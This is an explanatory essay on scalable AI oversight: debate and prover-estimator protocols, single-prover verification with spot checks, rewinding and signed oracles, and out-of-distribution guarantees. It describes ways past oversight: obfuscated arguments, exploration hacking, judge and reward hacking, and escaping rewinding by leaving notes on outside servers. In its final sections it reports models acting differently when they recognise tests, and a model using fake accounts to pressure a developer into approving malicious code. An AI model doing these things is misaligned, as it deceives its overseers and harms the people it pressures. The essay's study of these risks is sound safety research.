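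The proof uses $H$ only as a black box, so a person can take its place. That way, nobody has to define "nice" in advance, but the judge still has to recognise it in whatever small point the debate ends on.

### Finding one wrong step in a million

Suppose a program starts with 0 and, at each step, squares its number, adds 1 and keeps the last two digits. In eight steps it produces 1, 2, 5, 26, 77, 30, 1 and 2. Alice claims that the final number is 5. Bob has run the program and disagrees.

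1. Alice has to say what the number was halfway through, after step 4. She says 26, which is right, so Bob disputes the second half.
2. She says the number after step 6 was 30. This is also right, so Bob disputes the last two steps.
3. She now needs a number after step 7 that leads to 5. She says 2, because $2^2+1=5$, and Bob disputes step 7.

The judge computes $30^2+1=901$, which ends in 01, not 02, so Alice loses. If she had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had nothing to attack.

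Halving three times isolates one step out of eight, and halving twenty times isolates one out of 1,048,576. The judge follows twenty exchanges and checks a single step, but Bob has to run all million steps himself to know the correct number at every midpoint. A computer can easily do that, but PSPACE also contains computations with $2^{100}$ steps, which no real debater could run.

Randomness causes a different problem. If every step involves a coin toss, Alice can report a run in which a thousand tosses all came up heads. This would almost never happen by chance, but no single step looks wrong.

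### An experiment with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise digits from a few random bright pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debate, two players who saw the whole picture took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest player won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

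Part of this gain comes from the format, since the judge chose between two digits instead of ten. In a harder version, the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge favoured any wrong one. The honest player then won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. These are fairer figures to compare with the judge's unaided scores.

The players were search programs with full access to the judge, so the experiment tested whether honesty has an advantage, not whether a model would learn to be honest. The rules prevented the players from lying about a pixel. Even so, some lies worked well, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. The honest player could reveal only bright pixels, so it couldn't point to a dark gap where an 8 would have a line.

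### Honest debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, one debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the other names one step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a task of $T$ steps, the honest debater needs time of order $T\log T$, and the number of questions for humans does not grow with $T$.

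People often disagree, so a second version works with probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes one study because of a methodological flaw, and estimates that 75% of people would agree that the study has this flaw. If Bob challenges her estimate, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. When the reasoning needs a random number, each debater gets a number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of the other, and they add the two and drop any whole part. The result is random if either number is, so Alice can no longer make a thousand coin flips all come up heads.

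Small errors in these probabilities can add up, so the theorem limits how much the outcome may depend on them. A procedure is $K$-Lipschitz if changing the probabilities of human answers by at most $\delta$ changes the probability of the final answer by less than $K\delta$. Suppose a conclusion requires a "yes" from each of 1,000 separate judgments. If every "yes" is certain, so is the conclusion, but if each is 99.9% likely, the conclusion has only a 37% chance. Changing each judgment's probability by 0.001 changes the conclusion's probability by 0.63, so $K$ must be over 600.

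The number of human judgments grows in proportion to $K^2$. In this example, it would be cheaper to have people check all 1,000 steps. The method saves work only if $K$ is much smaller than $\sqrt T$, and the constants are large too. With $K=1$, the published protocol asks for about 20 million judgments on the disputed step, because the judge has to measure a probability to within 1/600. (A computer-checked version of the proof has different constants.)

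The honest debater also has to predict human judgments accurately and write out an argument that a person could check in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that this argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. When it is, the debaters have to break claims into smaller ones and explore only part of the argument, as in the halving example.

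### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a problem with debate. In their experiments, people played both debaters, on subjects including physics, and the dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater had no way to locate. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that it isn't prime, but Alice claims that it is, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't reliably tell which without factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. If he guesses one of the two ranges, Alice can split it in two and he faces the same problem again.

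The judge can't side with Bob whenever he insists that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument. Checking a random step rarely helps either. If there is one flaw in a million steps, it would take about a million debates with random checks to expose it once.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat a real debate, since the judge could learn to distrust arguments about factors. The physics arguments were harder to recognise. The dishonest debater builds one by picking a plausible subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong, arguing that it supports their answer, and repeating the process. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

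This is a serious problem because experts often know more than they can prove to a layperson. They may recognise the right answer from experience, but that doesn't help them find the mistake in an argument with a completely different structure. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge should trust an argument only if random checks would probably reveal a flaw. Such an argument must be either fairly short or robust enough to hold despite a few errors.

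### Prover-estimator debate

A protocol from 2025 relies on robust arguments of this kind. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a corrected version, after three of its authors, including Jiawei Li, whom Aaronson's grant supports, found and fixed an error in the main theorem.

Bob, the estimator, now only has to say how likely each claim is, instead of finding the flaw. Alice, the prover, has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

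1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is "yes". A random draw with that probability produces a "yes" or a "no", and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into $q$ subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
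4. A random draw from these probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, which determines whether the main claim would be true. Alice gains the difference between this result and Bob's earlier probability if she predicted its direction, and loses it if she predicted the opposite.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they return to step 2 with higher stakes. In the last round, human judgment takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

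Suppose Alice again claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these subclaims is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can express this uncertainty by giving each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice then has to pick a range and say whether 90% is too high or too low. If she says it is too low, then once the truth is known she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing.

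A dishonest Bob could use the same trick against ten true subclaims. He would be only slightly wrong about each, but his numbers would imply that the whole argument fails. To protect an honest Alice, the theorem requires her argument to be stable. Her breakdown into subclaims is $\rho$-stable if the main answer is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$ whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, however the errors are related.

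For example, suppose that 8 out of 12 studies find that a drug works. If a random 2 of those 8 are wrong, each has a 25% chance of being wrong, but the majority disappears every time, so $\rho=4$. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has $\rho=10$, because if one random subclaim is wrong, each has a 10% chance of being wrong, but the argument fails every time.

The stakes grow by a factor of $\rho$ per round, so that catching Bob late makes up for earlier losses. If the breakdown has $d$ levels, an honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim expects a total reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, however powerful Bob is. If Alice is right on only a fraction $c$ of questions, some Bob with moderately more computing power can hold her average to

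$$\frac{c}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is an error that shrinks as Bob's computing power grows. Being right more often therefore pays. Suppose Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds nearly the best reply. If nearly all questions have stable arguments that she can make, then at equilibrium she is right on more than $1-5\varepsilon$ of them, where $\varepsilon$ is the chosen tolerance.

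If Alice knows the answer but has no stable argument for it, the protocol rejects her argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, and a developer could notice it because Alice's average reward would fall below a known threshold. Mathematical proofs are likely to be rejected this way, since one wrong step can invalidate them. The paper suggests having a computer check any proofs in an argument and debating only the rest. Ordinary reasoning can be unstable too. The UK AI Security Institute expects most computations to contain at least one unstable point, such as an early misreading of the question that makes everything after it wrong.

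Stability also makes training faster. With 12 subclaims at each of five levels, a simple recursive debate would catch a single flaw about once in 250,000 debates. If $\rho=4$, prover-estimator debate gives a useful signal after on the order of 1,000. But the bound on Bob's computing power contains the factor $2^{3q}$, which is about 69 billion for 12 subclaims, so Alice can use only a few subclaims at a time.

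### What the guarantees assume

The theorems show that honesty wins under the right conditions, and they rely on training to make a debater honest. Even if both AIs would like to mislead the judge, each gains by exposing the other. But an AI that cares about more than its reward might hold back. The UK AI Security Institute lists this as an open problem called exploration hacking, where a debater avoids giving its best answers so that training can't reinforce them. *How to Avoid Debate* argues that it may be unrealistic to assume that one debater is truthful and that both are equally capable, and studies protocols with a single AI instead.

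Two copies of one model have equal abilities, but their positions in the debate can still differ. In the six-pixel digit game, the honest player won 90.4% of the time when moving second and 87.4% when moving first. Prover-estimator debate deliberately gives Bob more computing power than Alice, which might not be feasible for a developer's strongest models.

It is also unclear whether training reaches the intended equilibrium. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a copy that starts lying again. The proof of the prover-estimator theorem shows that a good Bob exists by describing a procedure for building him, but nobody can run this procedure because every step requires the true answers. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) therefore argues that learning, which the PSPACE result leaves out,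 should be central to research on supervising stronger AI.

The assumption about the judge worries me less when errors are random, since a developer can average them out by asking more people.

Systematic errors are more dangerous because asking more people doesn't help if most of them share a false belief, and training rewards debaters for steering arguments towards that belief. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when the judge is wrong about some questions. One idea is to assume judges are wrong on a small, unknown share of questions and have the protocol report uncertainty whenever errors on such a share could change the answer.

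### Experiments with people and language models

In several experiments from 2023 and 2024, summarised in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Without a hidden text, judges weren't consistently more accurate after a debate than when they answered alone.

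Irving and colleagues had also worried that people would keep believing what they already believed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in experiments with 507 people, on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about. About half started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. In the main experiment, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

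Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After a consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. The gain from debate is large, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their test gave a p-value of 1.0 for that increase, so it is no evidence of a real effect. The best result came from groups of people with weighted votes, whose accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

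Language models gained less as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. In panels of similar models, judges in the minority abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The weaker results for model judges matter because human time is expensive, and models were already expected to judge most debates in the 2018 proposal. The debaters' advantage over the judge may explain some of the mixed results. Carro and colleagues report that Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

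The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments had not been trained to win. Such training rewards a model for exploiting the judge's weaknesses, and *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning easily exploits off-the-shelf language models that judge answers to grade-school maths problems.

Debate seems to reduce this problem. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Carro and colleagues, 2026) compared it with training in which a single model answers and an AI judge scores the result. In the debate version, one player proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and the judge decides. This led to less reward hacking, which means earning high scores by exploiting the judge's flaws instead of by answering well. Carro and colleagues call this the first evidence of this effect from debate training. In another 2026 experiment, Wells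 and colleagues found that debate training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but that the debaters also learned to fool the judge.

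## Checking one untrusted AI without an honest opponent

Debate works only if one of the two AIs argues for the truth, and a developer may not have a model it trusts to do that. Guan and colleagues point out that supervision matters most when nobody knows whether any of the models is honest. Cryptographers have studied how to check a single untrusted prover since the 1980s. Three papers from 2026 examine how much of that work still applies when the computation depends on human judgment.

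### Why classical proofs need the whole computation

In the counting example from the last section, the verifier finished by computing the polynomial $g$ at 100 random numbers. This is possible because a polynomial can be evaluated at any numbers. For example, the formula "$x$ and $y$" becomes $xy$, which equals 35 when $x=5$ and $y=7$, even though a switch is only ever 0 or 1.

Suppose part of the formula is "a lawyer would call this clause enforceable", where the switches spell out the clause in binary. To finish the check, the verifier would have to ask the lawyer about a clause whose first bit is 5. The lawyer can't answer because no such clause exists, and nobody can write the lawyer's judgment as a polynomial instead. A cleverer proof wouldn't help, because Chang and colleagues proved in 1994 that the theorem IP = PSPACE is false for a random oracle.

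Debate, by contrast, relativizes, meaning that its guarantees hold whatever oracle the computation uses, because it ends on an ordinary question that a person can answer. *How to Avoid Debate* quotes the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team as saying that "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". This is a rule of thumb for human judges, and the classical theorems do apply when the judge is a program that anyone can read.

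### When one answer flips the result

Suppose a procedure asks people a million yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is even. Changing any one answer changes the result.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that no protocol with a single prover can check all such computations with few oracle queries. (The ROM is the random oracle model, in which the oracle's answers are random but fixed.) For some computations of $t$ steps, the verifier has to make on the order of $t$ queries, about as many as it would need to run the computation without help. The theorem holds even if the verifier can exchange many messages with the prover, can spend far more than $t$ steps on other work, and only has to guard against cheating provers with limited computing power, so cryptography does not avoid this limit.

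In the million-question example, a cheating prover can pick one question at random, pretend its answer was the opposite, and then behave exactly as an honest prover would if that were true. This makes its claim about the total false. A verifier that asks 1,000 of the questions has at most a 0.1% chance of asking the altered one. If it doesn't ask that question, it sees exactly what it would see in an honest run where that one answer was different, and it would have to accept that run.

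An honest opponent solves this problem. If Alice and Bob disagree about the count, twenty halvings narrow their dispute to one question, as in the last section, and the judge asks a single person. The judge also has to follow the exchange. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that this extra work is unavoidable, because even a judge who can flip coins needs on the order of $\log n$ queries if the result depends on all $n$ inputs.

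The impossibility theorem is about random oracles, and human judgment isn't random. In slides on the theorem, Barbara and colleagues note that if an oracle is easy to predict, the verifier can learn it and use classical proofs on the learned version. For example, a developer could train a small network to imitate the lawyer and use classical proofs on the network, because its weights are written out in full. But the proof would certify the network's verdict, and someone would still have to show that the lawyer agrees with it.

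### Computations that tolerate some wrong answers

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, July 2026) gets around the theorem by considering only $\varepsilon$-robust computations, whose output stays the same when anyone changes up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers. A prover must falsify more than that fraction to pass off a wrong output, and random checks can catch this.

For example, if more than 5% of the answers must be false, the probability that 60 random checks all miss is less than

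$$0.95^{60}\approx 0.046,$$

so the verifier catches the cheat with probability about 95%. This works equally well for a thousand questions or a billion.

Spot checks are not enough by themselves, because the model could decide which answers to falsify after learning which ones the verifier will check. The simplest protocol prevents this in three steps:

1. The model lists every question and answer in the computation and sends a short fingerprint of the list, made with a hash function.
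2. It uses a classical proof system to show that a list with this fingerprint leads to the claimed output. No oracle is involved here, because the answers are already in the list.
3. The verifier picks entries at random. The model reveals them, with evidence that they match the fingerprint, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle.

The number of questions is on the order of $1/\varepsilon$. The fingerprint is secure only if the model can't find two lists with the same fingerprint, so this version protects only against provers with limited computing power.

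A second version needs no cryptography but is less efficient. The number of questions also grows with $d$, the number of rounds in which new questions depend on earlier answers. The verifier's running time includes a term proportional to the circuit's depth times the number of false answers the computation tolerates. With a million questions and $\varepsilon$ at 5%, the computation tolerates 50,000 false answers, so this term is proportional to 50,000 times the depth.

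The definition of robustness is especially strict when later questions depend on earlier answers. One false answer near the start can change which questions are asked afterwards, so people truthfully answer the wrong ones. Chen, Kalai and Xi count all of this as one change, and a robust computation must still give the same output.

### Oracles that are polynomials

Their other protocol assumes that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial but makes no assumption about the computation. This gives the oracle the algebraic structure that human judgment lacks, and the verifier needs to ask only one question.

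Suppose the oracle squares numbers modulo 101, and the computation queries it on 2, 3 and 4. The model encodes the queries as the polynomial $G(i)=i+1$ and the answers as $F(i)=(i+1)^2$, which gives 4, 9 and 16 for $i=1,2,3$. To claim 17 for the last answer, it needs a different quadratic. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the false one matches the true one only at $i=1$ and $i=2$. The verifier picks $i$ at random from the 101 possible values, gets $G(i)$ and $F(i)$ from the model, and uses the oracle to check that $F(i)$ is the square of $G(i)$. This catches the false answer with probability 99/101, or about 98%. With a field of realistic size, the chance of missing it is negligible.

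The model must commit to both polynomials before it receives $i$. The commitment scheme relies on the hardness of the short integer solution problem, a lattice problem.

Unlike a person, a database can serve as this oracle, because a standard method extends any table of bits to a low-degree polynomial. But the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry in the table, so the verifier's single question takes little work only if someone trustworthy has already read the whole database.

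### Questioning a model that cannot remember

A developer who runs a model can save its state, ask it a question, restore the saved state, and ask it something else, so that the model has no memory of the first question. Cryptographers usually assume that the verifier can't do this, because the prover runs on someone else's computer. Guan and colleagues (October 2026) built a protocol on this ability, which they call rewinding. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano had proposed a related idea for debate, in which one debater cross-examines the other, and the debater being questioned can't see its own earlier answers.

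Rewinding replaces the fingerprint. The model works out its full list of questions and answers, plus some extra encoding, but doesn't send it. The verifier then saves the model's state, asks for entry 17, restores the state, and asks for entry 4,002. The second answer can't depend on the first question, so the model can do no better than if it had fixed the list in advance.

The computation still has to be robust, this time only on the input in question. The protocol has these guarantees:

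- An honest model always convinces the verifier.
- A cheating model succeeds with probability at most one third per run, however much computing power it has. Repeating the protocol 26 times brings this below $2^{-40}$.
- The verifier asks the oracle on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ questions.
- After reading the circuit once, the verifier needs time roughly proportional to the lengths of the input and output plus $1/\varepsilon$. The size of the computation hardly matters.
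- The honest model's work grows only in proportion to the size of the computation.

None of this depends on a hardness assumption. Guan and colleagues consider that an advantage because AI is putting such assumptions under more scrutiny. They cite October's results on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and elliptic curves.

They tested the protocol with the handwritten digits from the first debate experiment. The oracle was a classifier built like that experiment's six-pixel judge. The computation showed the classifier up to $2^{26}$ (67 million) random six-pixel views of one picture and reported whether it favoured a particular digit in most of them. With an error probability of $2^{-40}$, the verifier queried the oracle a median of about 76 times. Evaluating the largest circuit directly takes all $2^{26}$ queries. At that size, the verifier took about an eighth as long as direct evaluation,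 and the prover took about 60 times as long.

The number 76 is almost entirely due to the task's robustness. On a typical picture, overturning the majority would require changing about 31% of the verdicts, and $0.69^{77}$ is below $2^{-41}$. Guan and colleagues also selected the 50 pictures for robustness, and they note that a verifier could have estimated the majority just as well by sampling about 76 views without a prover. The experiment therefore measures the protocol's overhead. The protocol would be useful for computations that do something more complicated with the answers, but nobody has tried this yet.

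Another test compared rewinding with Flock, a fast existing proof system, on a computation without an oracle. The rewinding prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. It skips the hashing, and it can run at a lower security setting because a prover interacting with the verifier gets only one attempt to cheat, whereas a Flock prover works alone and can keep trying until the random choices favour it. The tests leave out the work of saving and restoring the prover, but a large language model has a lot of state to copy.

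The guarantee fails if the model can store information anywhere that the developer doesn't rewind. For example, the model could record in a file on another server that the verifier asked about entry 17, then read the file after the restore and adjust its next answer to fit. An AI agent with web access has many places to leave such a note, including any website it consults as an oracle. Rewinding is therefore much easier to apply to an isolated model than to the agents developers now deploy.

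### Checking without seeing the data

Suppose a drug company wants to convince a partner that an AI-designed molecule passes certain laboratory tests, without revealing the molecule's structure. A zero-knowledge proof would show that the claim is true and reveal nothing else. Cryptographers have known for decades how to construct such proofs for ordinary computations, but this claim depends on laboratory results, which are modeled as answers from an oracle.

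Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, proved that this is impossible in general, even if the verifier can spend much longer than the original computation took. They also showed that it is impossible to achieve a weaker goal, where the verifier may learn something about the secret but can't recover it or find another one that would pass.

The proof uses a table of random bits with $2^m$ rows and $m$ columns. Each row stands for a molecule and each column for a test, with 0 meaning a pass. The prover claims to know a molecule that passes every test. On average one row is all zeros, but about 37% of large tables have no such row. A cheating prover picks a random molecule, pretends that it passed every test, and then follows the honest prover's instructions. The verifier has to accept if the molecule really passed and reject if no molecule did. These two situations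 differ in only one row of the table, so the verifier can distinguish them only by requesting a test of that molecule, which requires knowing its structure.

A second AI doesn't help. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can tell the judge. If only one knows it, the judge and the other debater together act as a single verifier, and the same proof applies.

Having the oracle sign its answers avoids this problem. The laboratory attaches a digital signature to each question and result, so nobody has to run the test again to check it. The model then proves, in zero knowledge, that it holds a complete record of the computation in which every signature is valid. To prove a false claim, it would have to forge a signature. Because the model is proving an ordinary mathematical statement, standard methods work if collision-resistant hash functions exist, meaning functions for which nobody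 can feasibly find two inputs with the same output.

The signed protocol doesn't need robustness or an honest opponent, so Chiesa and colleagues also offer it as a new approach to scalable oversight. It relies on a signer who signs only genuine answers, protects the key and is allowed to see every question. It also saves no human labour, because the model needs a real signature on every answer, and a computation with a million human judgments needs a million signatures. In the other protocols, a model that predicts people's answers well could fill in most of its list itself, and people would answer only the questions that the verifier checks. Signing every answer is acceptable if the signer is a laboratory that was going to run the tests anyway, or trusted hardware attached to a database, but not if the signer is a physician.

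### What each protocol takes on trust

The table compares these protocols with debate, using the result in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* that the number of human judgments in a debate can stay constant however long the computation is.

| Protocol | What the verifier must trust | Condition on the task | Verifier's questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | One of two equally able AIs is honest | None in the simplest version | A constant number |
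| Spot checks with a fingerprint | A hash function | $\varepsilon$-robust | About $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Spot checks without cryptography | Nothing further | $\varepsilon$-robust | About $d/\varepsilon$ |
| Polynomial oracle | The hardness of a lattice problem | The oracle has low degree | 1 |
| Rewinding | The developer controls everything the model can remember | $\varepsilon$-robust | About $1/\varepsilon$ |
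| Signed oracle | The signer and a hash function | None | None, but the oracle signs every answer |

All six protocols also treat the oracle's answers as the truth, so they will reproduce any mistaken belief that people share.

### Which real tasks are robust?

Three of the protocols depend on robustness, and nobody has measured how common it is. Chen, Kalai and Xi consider it a natural assumption, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could overturn means little. They leave open which realistic tasks satisfy it.

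Random checks would probably miss the error in their own opening example, at least as they describe it. A model writes a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. If the contract has 1,000 passages and one is bad, the model only has to falsify one answer in 1,000, and sixty random checks would catch this 6% of the time. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records to decide which laws the company broke, where a single page could determine the answer.

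Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people. This reduces random mistakes but does little against a prover who chooses where to lie. If five people judge each passage of the contract, the model has to falsify three answers out of 5,000, an even smaller fraction than before. Redundancy doesn't help with the million questions either. However often a procedure repeats them, at least one question makes up at most a millionth of the answers, and reversing all the answers to that question flips the result. Redundancy can't make every task robust, because spot checks would then contradict the impossibility theorem.

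Tasks that depend on an overall tendency are more promising. If 800 of 1,000 reviewers prefer one answer, a cheat has to falsify 300 verdicts to remove the majority. If the vote is 501 to 499, one false verdict is enough, so the verifier needs reason to believe the vote is lopsided before relying on spot checks. In the digit experiment, the researchers could calculate the margin because they had already computed all the verdicts.

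Robustness therefore suits questions about average quality, such as whether most readers would find a summary accurate. Many safety questions instead depend on whether there is a single exception. The claim "None of this agent's million actions was harmful" is false if even one was, and spot checks would probably miss it. Debate can handle such a claim if an honest opponent can find the harmful action and point to it.

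The single-prover protocols also require the verifier to specify the computation in advance, including which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. A developer can do this for a vote or a checklist, but no such specification exists for a task that people don't know how to do themselves. Chen, Kalai and Xi list this case as an open problem.

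## What can be proved about behaviour outside the training distribution

The protocols in the last two sections check answers that an AI has already given. Before releasing a model, a developer also wants to know how it will behave on inputs nobody has tried. Aaronson claims that, from a certain perspective, this is the alignment problem. Any model that a reputable company releases will already have told its testers that it wants to be honest and would never help anyone build a biological weapon. The model may go on acting that way, or it may have recognised the test and be waiting to act differently, but it would give the same answer to every question the testers ask in either case.

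A distribution gives the probability of each possible input. A model generalises within a distribution if it does well on new inputs drawn with the same probabilities as its training examples. It generalises out of distribution if it still does well when those probabilities change.

### The classical guarantee

In the 1980s, beginning with work by Leslie Valiant, theorists explained when a rule that fits its training examples will also fit new ones. Suppose a learner picks a rule from a finite set $H$ that contains the true rule, and the examples are independent draws from one distribution. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs has a chance of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ of fitting $m$ random examples, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is less than $|H|e^{-\varepsilon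 m}$. To keep this below $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule that fits this many examples is right on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new inputs. Theorists call this "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning.

If there are $2^{1000}$ rules and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.01$, then $\ln|H|$ is about 693 and $\ln 100$ is about 4.6, so 70,000 examples are enough. This number is so small because it grows only logarithmically with the number of rules.

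Many useful sets of rules are infinite, such as all the ways of dividing a plane with a straight line. Blumer and colleagues dealt with these in 1989 by using the VC dimension, $d$, which also set the limits of backdoor defence earlier. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give the result in this form, where $C$ is a constant:

$$m \ge \frac{C\,d}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}.$$

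Halfspaces, which are rules that divide $n$-dimensional space in two with a flat boundary, have VC dimension $n+1$. In a plane the VC dimension is 3, because lines can label three suitably placed points in every possible way but cannot do this for any set of four points.

Modern neural networks do much better than these theorems predict. Their VC dimension is typically too large, relative to the amount of training data, for the theorems to give a useful guarantee. Even with a theorem that fixed this, a developer would still have to assume that the inputs in training and in use come from the same distribution.

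### When the inputs change

Suppose that one kind of request makes up 0.1% of inputs in training but 20% in deployment. A model that gets all of these requests wrong and everything else right has an error rate of 0.1% in training, well within the guaranteed limit of 1%, but 20% in deployment.

To see how bad this can get in general, let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the probabilities of input $x$ in training and in use, and let $W$ be the largest value of $q(x)/p(x)$. If $f$ is the true rule and $h$ is the learned one, then

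$$\text{err}_{\text{use}}(h)=\sum_{h(x)\ne f(x)} q(x)\;\le\; W\sum_{h(x)\ne f(x)} p(x)=W\cdot\text{err}_{\text{train}}(h).$$

In the example, $W$ is 200, provided requests of this kind keep their relative frequencies. To guarantee an error of 1% in use, the developer needs an error of 0.005% in training. That takes 200 times as many examples, or 14 million instead of 70,000.

If even one input in use never occurs in training, $p(x)$ is zero for that input, $W$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Aaronson and colleagues relax the ratio slightly by ignoring any event with a probability below $\varepsilon$ in use. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the guarantee still holds if new inputs make up 0.5% of use, since the model can get all of them wrong and still meet the target. It fails once new inputs reach 1%.

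Aaronson and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photos whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. One rule that fits these photos is to identify the animal. Another is to identify the animal if the pixel is red and give the opposite answer if it is yellow. Nobody expects a real classifier to learn the second rule, but classical theory does not rule it out, so the theory cannot guarantee correct answers once that one pixel changes. If the red pixel is replaced by some sign that a test is under way, the first rule corresponds to a model that is always honest and the second to a model that is honest only in tests.

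### Evidence that models recognise tests

Current models pick up such signs. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, from pre-release tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they anticipated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

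There is less evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

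Anthropic's audits look at a model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge found that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company gives little or no estimate of how much test awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

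AISI and Anthropic already disagree about a case of this kind. During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found it the most aggressive of the models they examined, but that they differ on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. The test results are consistent with either explanation.

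Models also make the opposite mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. So the relevant cue is whatever the model takes to be a sign of a test, rightly or wrongly. That belief doesn't explain every attack, since Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

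Under the density-ratio bound, more realistic tests reduce the number of examples needed. If a fraction $a$ of test inputs look to the model exactly like real use, and occur with the same relative frequencies, then $W$ is at most $1/a$. On the optimistic assumption that this was true of the 4% of cases in which Mythos 5.2 did not raise the possibility of a test, $W$ would be at most 25, and the 70,000 examples would become about 1.7 million, which is feasible. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and if it always recognises tests, $a$ is zero and no number of tests is enough.

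### Measuring only the differences that matter

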